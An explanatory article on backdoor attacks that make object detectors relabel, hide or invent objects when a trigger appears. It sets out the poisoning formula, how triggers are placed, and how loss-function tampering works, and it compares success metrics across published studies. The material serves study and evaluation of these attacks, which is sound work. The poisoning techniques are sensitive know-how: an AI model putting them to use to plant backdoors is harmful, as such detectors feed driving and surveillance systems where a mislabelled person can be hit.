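# Backdoor attacks that redirect an object detector to a chosen class

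## What an object detector reports and how a backdoor can change it

An object detector finds the objects in an image and gives each one a class label and a position. The number of objects varies from picture to picture, whereas an image classifier gives the whole picture one label. In COCO, a collection of everyday photographs commonly used to train and test detectors, a training image contains about seven labelled objects on average and up to 63 (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020, *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*). Driver assistance, video surveillance and medical image analysis all use detectors. Other software then makes decisions from the detector's list of objects, so a wrong entry can lead to a wrong action.

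A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a detector during training. The detector performs normally on ordinary images but misbehaves when an image contains a particular pattern or object, called the trigger. In a redirection attack, the detector still draws a box in the right place around the attacked object but labels it as a class the attacker chose. Other backdoors make the detector miss objects, report objects that aren't there, or get its whole output wrong. Studies often measure these different failures with the same accuracy figure, which makes them easy to confuse.

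### Boxes, classes and scores

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, write a detector's output as a set of triples, each containing a class, a bounding box and a confidence score. The bounding box is an upright rectangle specified by four numbers, and the score runs from 0 to 1. The running example here is a camera on a moving vehicle that films a parked car on the left, a bus ahead and a person at the kerb. A detector that works correctly returns three triples, perhaps a car at 0.93, a bus at 0.88 and a person at 0.90, each with its rectangle.

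Those three entries remain from a much larger set of candidates, which different detectors produce in different ways. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain an object of any class, then classify each region and adjust its edges. One-stage detectors such as YOLO and FCOS skip the proposals and compute boxes and class scores directly, at positions spread densely over the image. Transformer detectors descend from DETR, which Carion and colleagues introduced. DETR always outputs the same number of predictions, well above the number of objects in a typical image. During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, and the correct answer for every unpaired prediction is "no object".

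Class scores come in two kinds, and the difference matters for backdoors. A softmax converts the network's raw outputs for all classes (the logits) into shares that add up to 1, so raising the share for "person" lowers the total for the other classes. Faster R-CNN and DETR use a softmax, with "background" or "no object" as one more class. Independent sigmoid scores rate each class separately, so two classes can both score high on the same box. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) uses independent scores because some image collections have overlapping labels, such as "woman" and "person", and a softmax assumes that each box has exactly one class. YOLOv3 also computes a separate objectness score for whether a box contains any object. Detectors in the same family can use different kinds of class score. DETR uses a softmax, but *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) lists DINO, a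 later transformer detector, with YOLO and FCOS as a system that uses independent scores.

### From candidates to an accuracy figure

A dense detector puts many overlapping boxes on the parked car, and two filters reduce their number. One drops every prediction that scores below a detection threshold. The other, non-maximum suppression (NMS), keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it too heavily, and repeats with the highest-scoring box still left. Common implementations do this separately within each class, so a "car" box and a "person" box on the same rectangle both survive. DETR does not use NMS because its one-to-one pairing in training already discourages duplicates.

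Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes 100 pixels square start out aligned and one shifts sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A shift of 50 pixels lowers it to 0.33.

*DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual rules for scoring predictions, which also use IoU. A prediction is a true positive if it has the right class and its IoU with a real object passes a set threshold, usually 0.5. Each real object can count toward only one true positive, so a second box on the same car is a false positive, as is a box with the wrong class. A real object that no prediction matches is a false negative. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found.

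To compute the average precision (AP) of one class, the evaluator sorts all predictions of that class by score and calculates precision and recall at each step down the list. AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve, ∫ P(R) dR. Suppose the test images contain two cars and the detector makes three "car" predictions: a correct one at 0.9, a wrong one at 0.8 and a correct one at 0.6. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5 and 2/3 from there to a recall of 1, so AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. Some studies compute it only at an IoU of 0.5. The COCO convention also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives lower numbers for the same detector, so figures from different papers are often not directly comparable.

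mAP has blind spots that suit an attacker. As Redmon and Farhadi complained, it depends only on the ranking of predictions within each class. If the wrong prediction in the example had scored 0.5 instead of 0.8, it would have come last and AP would have been a perfect 1, false alarm included. Averaging over classes hides things too. If a detector for COCO's 80 classes lost one class entirely, and that class had an AP of 60, mAP would fall by 0.75 points. A buyer who checks mAP on clean images will notice a ruined detector. The same check gives little chance of noticing a narrow fault, and none of noticing a fault that stays dormant until a trigger appears.

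### How a backdoor gets in

Backdoors came to detection from image classification, where Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described them in 2017 in a paper that included a test with a stop sign. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, carried the method over. The attacker picks a share of the training images, the poisoning rate, and blends the trigger into each one:

x_poisoned = α ⊗ x_trigger + (1 − α) ⊗ x

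Here x is the original image, ⊗ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and α sets how strongly the trigger shows at each pixel, with 1 fully replacing the original. The attacker also changes the annotations of these images, the lists of true classes and boxes from which the detector learns. Training then runs as usual. The network learns to fit the clean images, which are normally the large majority, and also learns to predict the altered annotations whenever the trigger is present.

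Chan and colleagues expected a backdoor to be harder to plant in a detector than in a classifier. A classifier has to connect the trigger with one label for the whole image, while a detector has to connect it with several objects at different positions, through several interacting modules. A successful attack must keep mAP on clean images close to that of a detector trained without poison, and the trigger must produce the intended effect. Researchers measure that effect with an attack success rate, which papers define differently.

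Attackers usually plant a backdoor by altering labels, but Dunnett and colleagues describe earlier work by Cheng, Hu and Cheng that made objects vanish or appear by manipulating the images while leaving every annotation correct.

Studies differ in how much access they assume the attacker has. In *BadDet*, the attacker releases a poisoned dataset on the internet and has no access to the training process. A stronger attacker runs the training or supplies a finished model. Dunnett and colleagues argue in *BadDet+* that this stronger attacker is realistic, because developers often outsource training, run it on cloud infrastructure or start from weights that somebody else trained. They also report that poisoned data alone does not reliably implant a backdoor. An attacker who controls training can change the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, to influence the class scores directly.

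The distinction also matters to a defender, because a data-only attacker leaves evidence in the dataset, where an auditor may find a car labelled "person". An attacker who controls training may deliver only the model, and may not have changed any labels.

### One street, several backdoors

Chan and colleagues write the annotation of an image as y = [o₁, …, oₙ], with one entry per object. Without the object's index, each entry is o = [c, a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂], the class followed by the top-left and bottom-right corners of the box. The attacker's chosen class is t. In the example of the car, the bus and the person at the kerb, t is "person", as in their own illustrations. The table also includes two attacks from *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which are meant to cause general failure.

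| Backdoor | Place of the trigger | Change to the annotation | Detector's report when the attack works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional misclassification attack (RMA) | On the parked car | [c, a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂] → [t, a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂] for each object with a trigger | A person where the car stands, plus the bus and the real person |
| Global misclassification attack (GMA) | Once, in the top-left corner of the image | The same replacement for every object | Three persons |
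| Object disappearance attack (ODA) | On the person | y → {o ∈ y : c ≠ t} | The car and the bus |
| Object generation attack (OGA) | On empty road | y → [o₁, …, oₙ, o_target], where o_target has class t and a box centred on the trigger | The car, the bus, the real person and a second person on the empty road |
| Sponge | Anywhere | None | A flood of false boxes |
| Blinding | Anywhere | None | Nothing, or close to nothing |

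RMA and GMA are the redirection attacks. They leave every bounding box in place and change only the class label. *ODPure* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors, likewise defines a misclassification attack as one that assigns an incorrect label while the bounding box remains accurate. ODA and OGA instead change the number of objects the detector reports.

Different kinds of attack can have the same effect on the road, so the effect alone is not enough to identify the attack. Chan and colleagues imagine a self-driving car braking sharply either because GMA makes its detector report "persons" all over the highway or because OGA makes it report a single person who is not there.

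The annotations alone do not separate RMA from GMA either. In the *BadDet* definition of RMA, the attacker stamps a trigger on every object outside the target class and relabels all of them, so the annotation contains only persons, as under GMA. The poisoned images differ only in the number and position of the triggers. No poisoned image of this kind shows a triggered car beside an untriggered bus that keeps its class, so a test has to establish whether the backdoor affects only the object with the trigger. Other versions of RMA can include such images. Armory's *Object Detection Poisoning*, the documentation of a test suite, describes an RMA limited to one source class, in which cars would receive the trigger and buses would not. When Dunnett and colleagues reran the *BadDet* attack, they poisoned exactly one object per image.

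In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) designed a disappearance attack that works on objects of any class. They write an annotation as [x̂, ŷ, w, h, c], which gives the box's centre, width and height and the object's class. The attack changes this to [x̂, ŷ, 0, 0, c], shrinking the box to nothing and keeping the class. Redirection with RMA instead overwrites the class and leaves the box unchanged. The trigger was a white patch at the centre of the object, covering 1% of the box, and the poisoning rate was 5%.

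On clean COCO images, a Faster R-CNN trained this way had an mAP of 36.9, against 37.4 for one trained without poison. On images where every object carried the patch, the poisoned detector's mAP fell to 10.6. The detector trained without poison scored 35.2 on those images, so the patch covering part of each object explains only a small part of the drop.

A detector's mAP can fall that far while it still finds most of the objects. Dunnett and colleagues trained the attack again and checked the objects one by one. On Faster R-CNN, mAP on triggered images was 3.75, but the original class was missing for only 44% of the triggered objects. On FCOS, mAP was 4.89 and the original class was missing for 29%. Both detectors also produced duplicate detections and "phantom" boxes nearby, probably because of the zero-sized boxes in training, and these extra boxes lowered mAP. DINO was the only detector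 on which a very low mAP (0.19) coincided with actual disappearance, at 98%.

*Detector Collapse*, by Zhang and colleagues, describes backdoors that make a detector fail across the whole image when a trigger appears anywhere in it. It assumes an attacker who controls training. The sponge attack adds terms to the loss that, on triggered images, raise the score for "there is an object here", increase the confidence of the candidates and shrink their boxes. Small boxes overlap less, so NMS cannot merge them, and the extra boxes also slow the system down. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, the time YOLOv5 took to process one COCO image rose from 5.1 to 114.3 milliseconds. The blinding attack instead pushes every region towards background and spreads probability across the classes until none scores highly. Wang and colleagues distinguish *Detector Collapse* from redirection by its lack of any fixed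 pairing between a class under attack and a class that replaces it.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their attacks with RMA and GMA. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, mAP on triggered images was 33.2 without a backdoor, 25.8 under RMA, 14.4 under GMA, 6.6 under blinding and 0.4 under the sponge. RMA and GMA look weak here largely because mAP measures damage rather than redirection. The test also put a single trigger at a random position in each image, where it will often touch no object. An RMA trigger has to be close to its object, and GMA in the *BadDet* design is designed for a trigger in the top-left corner. Even with ideal placement, mAP could not distinguish a perfect GMA from perfect blinding, because both would bring mAP against the true labels close to zero, even if GMA made the detector report a street full of persons while blinding made it report nothing.

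### What has to happen to the class scores

Redirection and disappearance come apart most cleanly in the class scores. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, look at the predictions that the detector's own matching procedure assigns to the attacked object. Write s_c for the score of class c in such a prediction, y for the true class and τ for the detection threshold. The conditions are:

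- Redirection: the largest s_c among the classes c ≠ y is at least τ.
- Disappearance: the largest s_c among all classes, y included, is below τ.

Any wrong class satisfies the first condition because the paper takes the defender's perspective, and a defender does not know which class the attacker chose. The attacker's requirement is stricter, since the score of the target class itself must reach τ.

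Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the class scores are independent, and the parked car has a trigger on it. If "person" scores 0.81 and "car" scores 0.12, the detector reports only a person, and redirection is complete. If "person" scores 0.81 and "car" scores 0.67, both pass the threshold, and the detector reports a person and a car in the same place. If "person" scores 0.31, "car" scores 0.22, and every other class scores lower, the car disappears from the output.

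The redirection condition holds in the first and second cases because it does not limit the score of the true class. Complete redirection also requires this limit, and Dunnett and colleagues introduced the true detection rate in *BadDet+* to check it.

A softmax makes a detector less likely to report one object under two classes, though it can still happen. Softmax scores sum to 1, so two classes cannot both score above 0.5, but the thresholds used in practice are often far lower. Armory's default is 0.05, so a prediction that scores 0.90 for "person" and 0.08 for "car" can be reported as both. Two candidate boxes on the same car can also get different classes, and NMS applied within each class keeps both.

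The conditions also differ in how many predictions they depend on. One prediction with a high "person" score is enough for a person to appear in the output, but the car disappears only if every candidate that covers it stays below the threshold. This may be part of why disappearance has proved harder to achieve with poisoned data alone.

### Disappearance as redirection to background

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett and colleagues argue that disappearance is a special case of RMA in which the target class is "background". Both attacks must first suppress confident predictions of the original class on the triggered object. RMA then replaces them with predictions of the target class, while disappearance leaves the object undetected. Leaving it undetected amounts to classifying it as background, because most detectors either have an explicit background class or treat a box as background when all its class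 scores are low.

The attack adds a single penalty to the training loss, which applies whenever a prediction overlaps a triggered object and still gives high confidence to the original class. The ordinary detection loss then steers the prediction towards either the target class or background, depending on the case.

Describing disappearance as redirection to a background class is almost literally accurate for detectors with a softmax. In DETR, "no object" is one of the softmax's classes, and Carion and colleagues compare its role to that of the background class in earlier detectors. The description is looser for detectors that score each class independently, because they have no background score to raise. Disappearance then only requires pushing scores down, while redirection also requires pushing one up. In the mitigation paper, which came from much the same group a few months later, Dunnett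 and colleagues treat the two attacks separately. They write that disappearance aims at the absence of any class rather than at misclassification, and they give each attack its own objective when searching for the perturbations that a defence should train against.

Treating missing boxes and wrong labels as one also obscures how strong the evidence is, because a missing box is weaker evidence of a working backdoor than a wrong label. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) reports a success rate of 1.0 throughout for disappearance attacks on GLIP, a detector that takes its class names as text, but warns that in many cases indiscriminate suppression of the class can produce this figure without a meaningful attack. A detector that never reports persons, for example, would miss every person with a trigger. Detectors also miss objects for ordinary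 reasons, such as when a patch hides part of the object, but they much more rarely give a well-placed box one particular wrong name.

The practical consequences also differ. After redirection, the vehicle's software still receives an obstacle at the right position but with the wrong class, whereas after disappearance it receives no obstacle. Chan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect a person and hits them.

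### What "targeted" refers to

The literature uses "target" in two senses. In image classification, a targeted attack makes the model output a class that the attacker chose in advance. RMA, GMA and OGA are targeted in this sense, because the attacker picks the class that the detector will report. In the *BadDet* account of ODA, however, the "target class" is the class whose objects disappear from the detector's output. Armory calls this the source class, which is clearer.

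Luo and colleagues call their attack untargeted because an object of any class can disappear. Dunnett and colleagues say the attacks in their mitigation study target objects but not classes, meaning that the backdoor affects the particular object that carries the trigger, whatever its class. An RMA that makes the detector report any triggered object as a person is therefore targeted in the sense that the attacker chooses the reported class, but untargeted in the sense that the attacked object can belong to any class.

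Papers use "targeted" and "untargeted" inconsistently. In a comparison of earlier attacks, Liu and colleagues list *BadDet+* under untargeted misclassification although it redirects objects to one chosen class, presumably because those objects can come from any class. Their summary of goals describes their own targeted misclassification as affecting objects from a specified category, but their formal definition assigns the target class to every box in the image. Their untargeted disappearance attack hides every object in the image, while the attack Luo and colleagues describe in the same terms hides only objects that carry the trigger. It is safer to state which objects can be attacked and which class the detector then reports than to call an attack targeted or untargeted.

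Liu and colleagues define untargeted misclassification as changing each label y to (y + 1) mod κ, where κ is the number of classes and the classes are numbered from 0 to κ − 1. Every object takes the name of the next class, and the last class wraps round to the first. PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection, has twenty classes. If these are numbered in alphabetical order, the detector would report a bus as a car, a car as a cat and a person as a potted plant.

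This is still redirection even though there is no common target class, because the attacker chooses a separate target in advance for each source class. The test of success is looser than the rule behind the labels, because any wrong class on a well-placed box counts. If the backdoor was supposed to turn a bus into a car, reporting the bus as a train would still count as a success, even though a detector without a backdoor might make the same mistake.

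## How redirection to a target class is measured

If an attacker wants a detector to report a bus as a car and it reports a train instead, the attack counts as a success under one scoring rule and a failure under another. Every published success rate depends on such rules. Chan and colleagues wrote an early set for object detectors, which later studies borrowed or amended. Chan and colleagues pair images with labels in three ways: clean images with their true labels, triggered images with the labels the attacker wants, and triggered images with their true labels. All their AP figures use an IoU threshold of 0.5.

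### Average precision and attack success rate

Clean mAP is the backdoored detector's mAP on images without the trigger. Chan and colleagues compare it with the mAP of a detector trained without poison, and they do the same for the AP of the target class alone. The separate comparison is useful because a backdoor might make the detector falsely report persons even without the trigger, which could lower the AP for "person" while hardly changing the mean. Both comparisons measure how much the backdoor harms detection when the trigger is absent, so they can't be used to judge whether the trigger works.

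Target-class AP on triggered images shows whether the target label appears. The evaluator puts the trigger in every test image, relabels every object as the target class and computes AP for that class. The new labels contain only that class, so this AP is also the mAP. If the target class is "person", a remaining "car" box cannot lower the AP, because AP for "person" ignores boxes of other classes. Detecting real persons raises it, even though the attack did not have to change their label. After Chan and colleagues used clean images to fine-tune a Faster R-CNN that had an RMA backdoor, its attack success rate was only 18.1%, but its target-class AP was still 36.4, probably in large part because of real persons.

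To measure the effect on the original labels, the evaluator scores detections on the same triggered images against the true annotations. A "person" box on a car counts as a false positive for "person", and a car without a "car" box counts as a false negative for "car". Successful redirection should therefore lower both the AP of the target class and the mAP. But a car that the detector misses altogether lowers the AP for "car" just as much as a car it labels as a person.

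The attack success rate (ASR) counts objects directly:

ASR = objects changed to the target class ÷ all objects whose true class is not the target class

A box counts if its confidence and its IoU with the object both exceed 0.5. The count excludes real people, which removes one weakness of target-class AP. The other remains, because an object detected as both a person and a car still counts as a full success.

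The definition also requires that the trigger caused the class to change, which an evaluator can establish only by running the detector on the same image without the trigger. In a crowded image, the correct box around a rider may have an IoU above 0.5 with the box of the motorbike. A count that skips the comparison would then score the motorbike as redirected.

The street with the car, the bus and the person shows how the measures differ. Suppose "person" is the target class, every box is well placed, every score is above 0.5, and the real person's box has the highest score of all the "person" boxes. The last column gives the share of attacked objects (the car and the bus) that keep their original label.

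| Detector's report with the trigger present | Target-class AP, attacker's labels | mAP, true labels | ASR | Original label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, bus, person: no effect | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Three persons: complete redirection | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Three persons, plus the car and the bus: duplicates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One person: the car and the bus disappear | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

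No single column separates all four outcomes. The two AP columns together separate them in this simple street example, but in a real test set AP also changes with stray boxes, loose boxes and ranking. If the detector scored both false person detections above the real one, the mAP for complete redirection would fall from 0.33 to 0.11, even though the same objects were redirected. ASR and the last column together also separate the outcomes, and are easier to interpret because they are shares of objects.

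### What mAP on triggered images leaves open

Disappearance attacks provide the best evidence that a low mAP does not prove a particular effect. The retrained attack by Luo and colleagues on Faster R-CNN resulted in an mAP of 3.75, but only 44.35% of the triggered objects disappeared. When Dunnett and colleagues tested their own disappearance attack on the same type of detector, mAP was 0.07 and 98.46% of the objects disappeared. Both mAP values look like total success next to the 37.0 that a Faster R-CNN trained without poison scores on clean images.

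On DINO, the order reversed. The older attack had the lower mAP (0.19 versus 0.86), while almost equal shares of objects disappeared (97.88% and 97.59%).

Part of the mismatch may arise because the mAP test puts a trigger on every object in the picture, whereas Dunnett and colleagues count disappearances with one triggered object at a time. Duplicates and phantom boxes still explain how mAP can fall sharply while most objects keep their label. Luo and colleagues reported six versions of AP, split by IoU threshold and object size, and all six can fall in the same way.

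A high mAP is more informative than a low one, because a class's AP cannot exceed its recall. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* reports an ASR of 1.00 for its redirection attack, TrAP, on a two-class set of mushroom photographs, but an mAP of 82.30 when the triggered images are scored against the true labels. If every attacked object had lost its original label, the non-target class would have had an AP of zero and mAP could not have exceeded 50. Even if the target class had an AP of 100, the other class would need an AP of about 65 to bring the mean to 82.30. The detector must therefore still have put the original label on roughly two thirds of the attacked objects or more. Some of these labels may have scored below 0.5, so a user with that threshold would not see them.

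The same reasoning applies to a GMA result that Chan and colleagues report for YOLOv3 on the PASCAL VOC 2007 images. ASR was 75.7%, but mAP against the true labels was 54.1. Three quarters of the attacked objects gained the label "person", and average recall across classes was still above one half, so many objects probably carried both labels.

### Counting the labels that survive

Dunnett and colleagues define the true detection rate (TDR) as the share of triggered objects for which the detector still reports the original class, at an IoU of at least 0.5. They compare its role to that of recovery accuracy in image classification, which measures how often a repaired classifier labels triggered images correctly. A high ASR with a low TDR means that the target label has mostly replaced the original. If both are high, the attack has mostly added a second label, and Dunnett and colleagues found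 that attacks that only poison data often do this.

ASR and TDR still do not give the share of objects that are completely redirected. Dunnett and colleagues report the two rates side by side without combining them. The calculation below is not theirs, but it requires only counting.

Take an invented test with 200 triggered objects. The detector puts a target-class box on 180 of them, so ASR is 90%. It still reports the original class for 120, so TDR is 60%. The number with both labels is unknown. It cannot exceed 120, since only 120 objects kept their original label. It cannot be below 100 either, because 180 and 120 add up to 300 and there are only 200 objects. The two extremes look like this:

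| Labels reported for the object | Fewest completely redirected | Most completely redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Target class only | 60 | 80 |
| Both classes | 120 | 100 |
| Original class only | 0 | 20 |
| Neither class | 20 | 0 |

Complete redirection therefore lies between 30% and 40%, far below the ASR of 90%. In general:

max(0, ASR − TDR) ≤ share completely redirected ≤ min(ASR, 1 − TDR)

The lower bound holds because the objects with both labels cannot outnumber those that kept the original label. The upper bound holds because a completely redirected object must have gained the target label and lost the original. Both rates must come from the same objects under the same thresholds.

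The distance between the bounds equals the smallest of ASR, TDR, 1 − ASR and 1 − TDR, which is 10 percentage points in the example. This makes the bounds tight for many published attacks. If ASR is 99% and TDR is 45%, complete redirection must lie between 54% and 55%, but if both rates are 50%, it could lie anywhere from 0% to 50%.

### Misses that have nothing to do with the trigger

Detectors miss some objects in ordinary pictures, so a TDR below 100% does not by itself show that the trigger suppressed anything. Suppose the backdoored detector in the example finds the original class on only 150 of the 200 objects when no trigger is present, a detection rate of 75%. If the TDR is 60%, the detector fails to report the original class for 80 objects, but the net loss from adding the trigger is only 30. The TDR should therefore be compared with the detection rate without the trigger, measured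 on the same objects in the same pictures.

One case in the open-vocabulary study shows how a count can mislead without this baseline. A comparison method had a disappearance ASR of 1.00 on a set of vehicle photographs, but the AP of the attacked class was 78.57 both with and without the trigger. The detector's scores for that class were probably below 0.5 with or without the trigger, so every object counted as vanished. AP stayed high because it depends on how detections are ranked. The detector would also have had a TDR of zero at that threshold, which an evaluator could mistake for perfect suppression.

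A patch can also affect detection by hiding part of an object, so researchers can check for this by running an unpoisoned detector on the triggered images. Chan and colleagues did this for disappearance and found an ASR below 5% in every case. For redirection, the equivalent control is the rate at which an unpoisoned detector gives triggered objects the target label. This rate should be close to zero, but confusable classes and overlapping objects can raise it.

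### How the test protocol changes the figure

In *BadDet*, Chan and colleagues report an ASR of 62.8% for RMA with Faster R-CNN on COCO. Dunnett and colleagues retrained the attack on the same type of detector and the same dataset and report 99.48%. They used a different trigger, trigger position, training setup and set of test objects, so nobody can attribute the 37-point gap to one cause. Some of these differences could produce a large gap on their own.

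Object size probably affects the measured attack success rate (ASR). Chan and colleagues divide by all non-target objects in the test set, and they attribute their lower ASR on COCO than on PASCAL VOC to COCO's many small objects. Dunnett and colleagues scale the trigger to 10% of the object's shortest side, cap it at 24 pixels and discard any trigger smaller than 4 pixels, which excludes objects whose shortest side is under 40 pixels. Suppose a test has 1,000 attacked objects, 400 of them below that limit, and the backdoor redirects 590 of the larger objects and 40 of the smaller ones. ASR is then 63% over all objects and 98% over the eligible ones. Both figures are correct, but the lower one is more relevant to an attacker who wants to redirect distant cars, because they appear small in the image.

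Tests also differ in how many triggers they put in a picture. Dunnett and colleagues make a separate test image for each eligible object and put the trigger on that object alone, so a picture with seven eligible objects yields seven tests. In the RMA tests by Chan and colleagues, and in the open-vocabulary study, every non-target object in a picture carries a trigger. A trigger on a bus might then help to redirect a car in the same picture, and the result would not show it. With a single trigger, the other objects act as a control. If the detector also assigns the target class to an untriggered bus, the backdoor is behaving like GMA. The evaluator has to count changes to the untriggered objects separately, since ASR covers only the attacked object.

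Trigger size can change the result even when the detector and the objects stay the same. Dunnett and colleagues tested this with the disappearance attack by Cheng, Hu and Cheng, which trains with triggers of one fixed size. On Faster R-CNN, ASR was 61.81% with triggers of that size and 38.23% with triggers scaled to each object. The same change lowered ASR by 23 points on FCOS and 19 on DINO. After training with triggers of random sizes, the two tests differed by at most 2.2 points on any of the three detectors. These results are for disappearance, but Liu and colleagues saw the same dependence with GMA on DETR. Their ASR peaked at 87% when the test trigger was 50 pixels, the size used in training, and was noticeably lower at other sizes.

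Most studies test the trigger where they placed it in training, which is the most favourable position. Liu and colleagues instead move it across the image and average the results:

TRE = (ASR₁ + ASR₂ + … + ASRₙ) ÷ n

TRE stands for "trigger radiating effect", and ASRᵢ is the success rate with the trigger at position i. The test placed the trigger at 144 positions, 50 pixels apart, on images 640 pixels square. For GMA backdoors trained with the trigger in the top-left corner, the average success rate was only about 4% for trigger sizes from 10 to 40 pixels. This average also depends on the area scanned, so it means little unless the study states that area. Scanning only an 80-pixel square around the training position gave an average of 12.8% for a 10-pixel trigger and 51.3% for a 50-pixel one.

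The IoU threshold has less influence, at least for the *BadDet+* attack. Dunnett and colleagues found that ASR and TDR stayed stable as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.8, and that both fell above that. At very strict thresholds, the fall in TDR could make an attack look more successful than it is, because a "car" box that sits slightly off the car no longer counts as a surviving label.

The confidence threshold needs the same care because lowering it can only add boxes. ASR and TDR therefore rise or stay the same, and some complete redirections become duplicates.

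Papers also define the poisoning rate differently, though readers often compare it with ASR to judge how much effort an attack takes. For Dunnett and colleagues, a rate of 50% means that half the images each contain one altered object. COCO has about seven objects per image, so this is roughly 7% of objects. In the RMA of Chan and colleagues, a rate of 30% means that every non-target object in 30% of the images carries a trigger and a new label, so this attack alters far more objects despite its lower rate.

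### Other criteria for success

Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) needed a further measure in *CIS-BA* because their trigger is an arrangement of objects. When a person holds an umbrella overhead, the backdoor activates and the detector labels the person as a stop sign. The rule that defines this arrangement uses only the two objects' bounding boxes. The umbrella's box must extend past the person's on both sides, and the top of the person's box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's. Lowering the umbrella slightly can break the rule even though the scene looks almost the same.

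The false trigger rate is the share of frames that don't meet the trigger rule but still set off the attack. For redirection, it averaged 1.13% on YOLOv3 and 3.92% on YOLOv8. These errors would barely affect clean mAP, because few ordinary test images come close to the trigger. An equivalent test for patch attacks could use patches similar to the trigger in colour or shape to measure how precisely the detector has learned it.

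Zhao and colleagues count video frames, whereas most studies count objects. They filmed at 60 frames per second, so their shortest clips, of 660 frames, last 11 seconds. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a success rate measured over thousands of them is based on far fewer independent trials.

Some studies reduce the result to pass or fail. The open-vocabulary study counts redirection as successful if ASR exceeds 0.5 and clean mAP is higher than before tuning. The mushroom result passes, although most attacked objects kept their original label somewhere in the output. The study's test for disappearance is stricter and requires the AP of the attacked class to fall by at least half on triggered images.

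The requirement on clean mAP is also lenient. The attacker adapts a pretrained detector to new images by training a small set of added inputs, called prompts, and this normally improves accuracy with or without a backdoor. On the vehicle photographs, mAP rose from 61.5 before tuning to 64.87 with the backdoor. Tuning the text prompts alone, without a backdoor, gave 66.8, about two points higher than the backdoored detector.

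Wang and colleagues use mAP cut-offs to choose backdoored detectors for testing a defence. They keep a detector only if its mAP at an IoU of 0.5 is above 0.6 on clean images and below 0.05 on triggered ones, and they apply the same limits to misclassification, disappearance and insertion attacks. These limits are reasonable for collecting detectors that clearly malfunction, but they do not establish that the detectors in the misclassification group output the intended class. The selected detectors also cannot be used to measure how often an attack works, because the failed attempts have been excluded.

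A cut-off of 0.05 mAP would not suit every dataset. Perfect redirection leaves real objects of the target class correctly labelled, so that class can keep an AP of up to 1. This contributes at most 0.0125 to mAP with COCO's 80 classes and at most 0.05, equal to the cut-off, with PASCAL VOC's 20. With only two classes it could contribute 0.5, and a perfect attack would then be counted as a failure.

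### What a study of redirection should give

Four counts describe the outcome for the attacked objects: target label only, both labels, original label only, and neither. If the 200 objects in the earlier example split into 70, 110, 10 and 10, ASR is 90%, TDR is 60%, and complete redirection is exactly 35%, so bounds are unnecessary. The same counts from other runs serve as the baselines.

| Detector and images | What the counts establish |
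|---|---|
| Backdoored detector, trigger on the object | ASR, TDR and complete redirection |
| Backdoored detector, same objects without the trigger | Ordinary misses and ordinary confusion with the target class |
| Detector trained without poison, trigger on the object | The effect of the patch as an obstruction |
| Backdoored detector, near copies of the trigger | False activation |
| Backdoored detector, untriggered neighbours of the object | Spread of the attack beyond the object |

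Papers that report these counts should also report mAP and the target class's AP on clean images, and compare both with those of a detector trained the same way but without the poison. They should also state the confidence and IoU thresholds, the minimum size for an object to be counted, the trigger's size and position in training and in testing, and the numbers of altered objects and altered images.

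Results are worth reporting for each source class because a pooled attack success rate can hide large differences. Chan and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning on clean images, the detector still labelled 38% of cars as persons with a confidence above 0.5, but only 5% of televisions.

The number of attacked objects matters for the same reason. The mushroom set has five validation images. If they contained ten attacked objects and the attack succeeded on all ten, the true success rate could still be as low as about 74% at the usual 95% confidence level.

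## Experiments that poison only the training data

An attacker who can only poison the training data does not control the loss function, the training schedule or the choice of detector. Chan and colleagues tested redirection under this limit in 2022, and later studies use their results as the baseline. They trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on poisoned versions of PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO. The target class was "person", the trigger was a small chessboard pattern blended into the image at half strength, and the poisoning rate was 30%.

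| Detector and dataset | RMA: ASR | RMA: clean mAP | GMA: ASR | GMA: clean mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC 2007 | 88.2% | 67.2 | 61.5% | 66.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 62.8% | 36.1 | 47.4% | 35.3 |
| YOLOv3, VOC 2007 | 75.7% | 74.8 | 75.7% | 73.2 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 59.4% | 53.4 | 48.5% | 52.4 |

Chan and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell by less than 10% relative to detectors trained without poison. Their object generation attack gives a closer comparison because it used the same detectors and datasets but poisoned only 10% of the images. Those detectors had a clean mAP of 69.6, 38.6, 78.7 and 54.1, in the order of the table. The RMA detectors scored 0.7 to 3.9 points lower, and the GMA detectors 1.7 to 5.5 points lower. The full loss from redirection is probably a little larger, since the generation attack may itself have lowered accuracy. Some loss is expected when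 30% of the images label every car, bus and dog as a person, because the detector has fewer correct examples of every other class.

The redirected boxes mostly had high confidence scores. The average was above 0.86 for RMA and above 0.8 for GMA, so raising the detection threshold somewhat would not have removed most of them.

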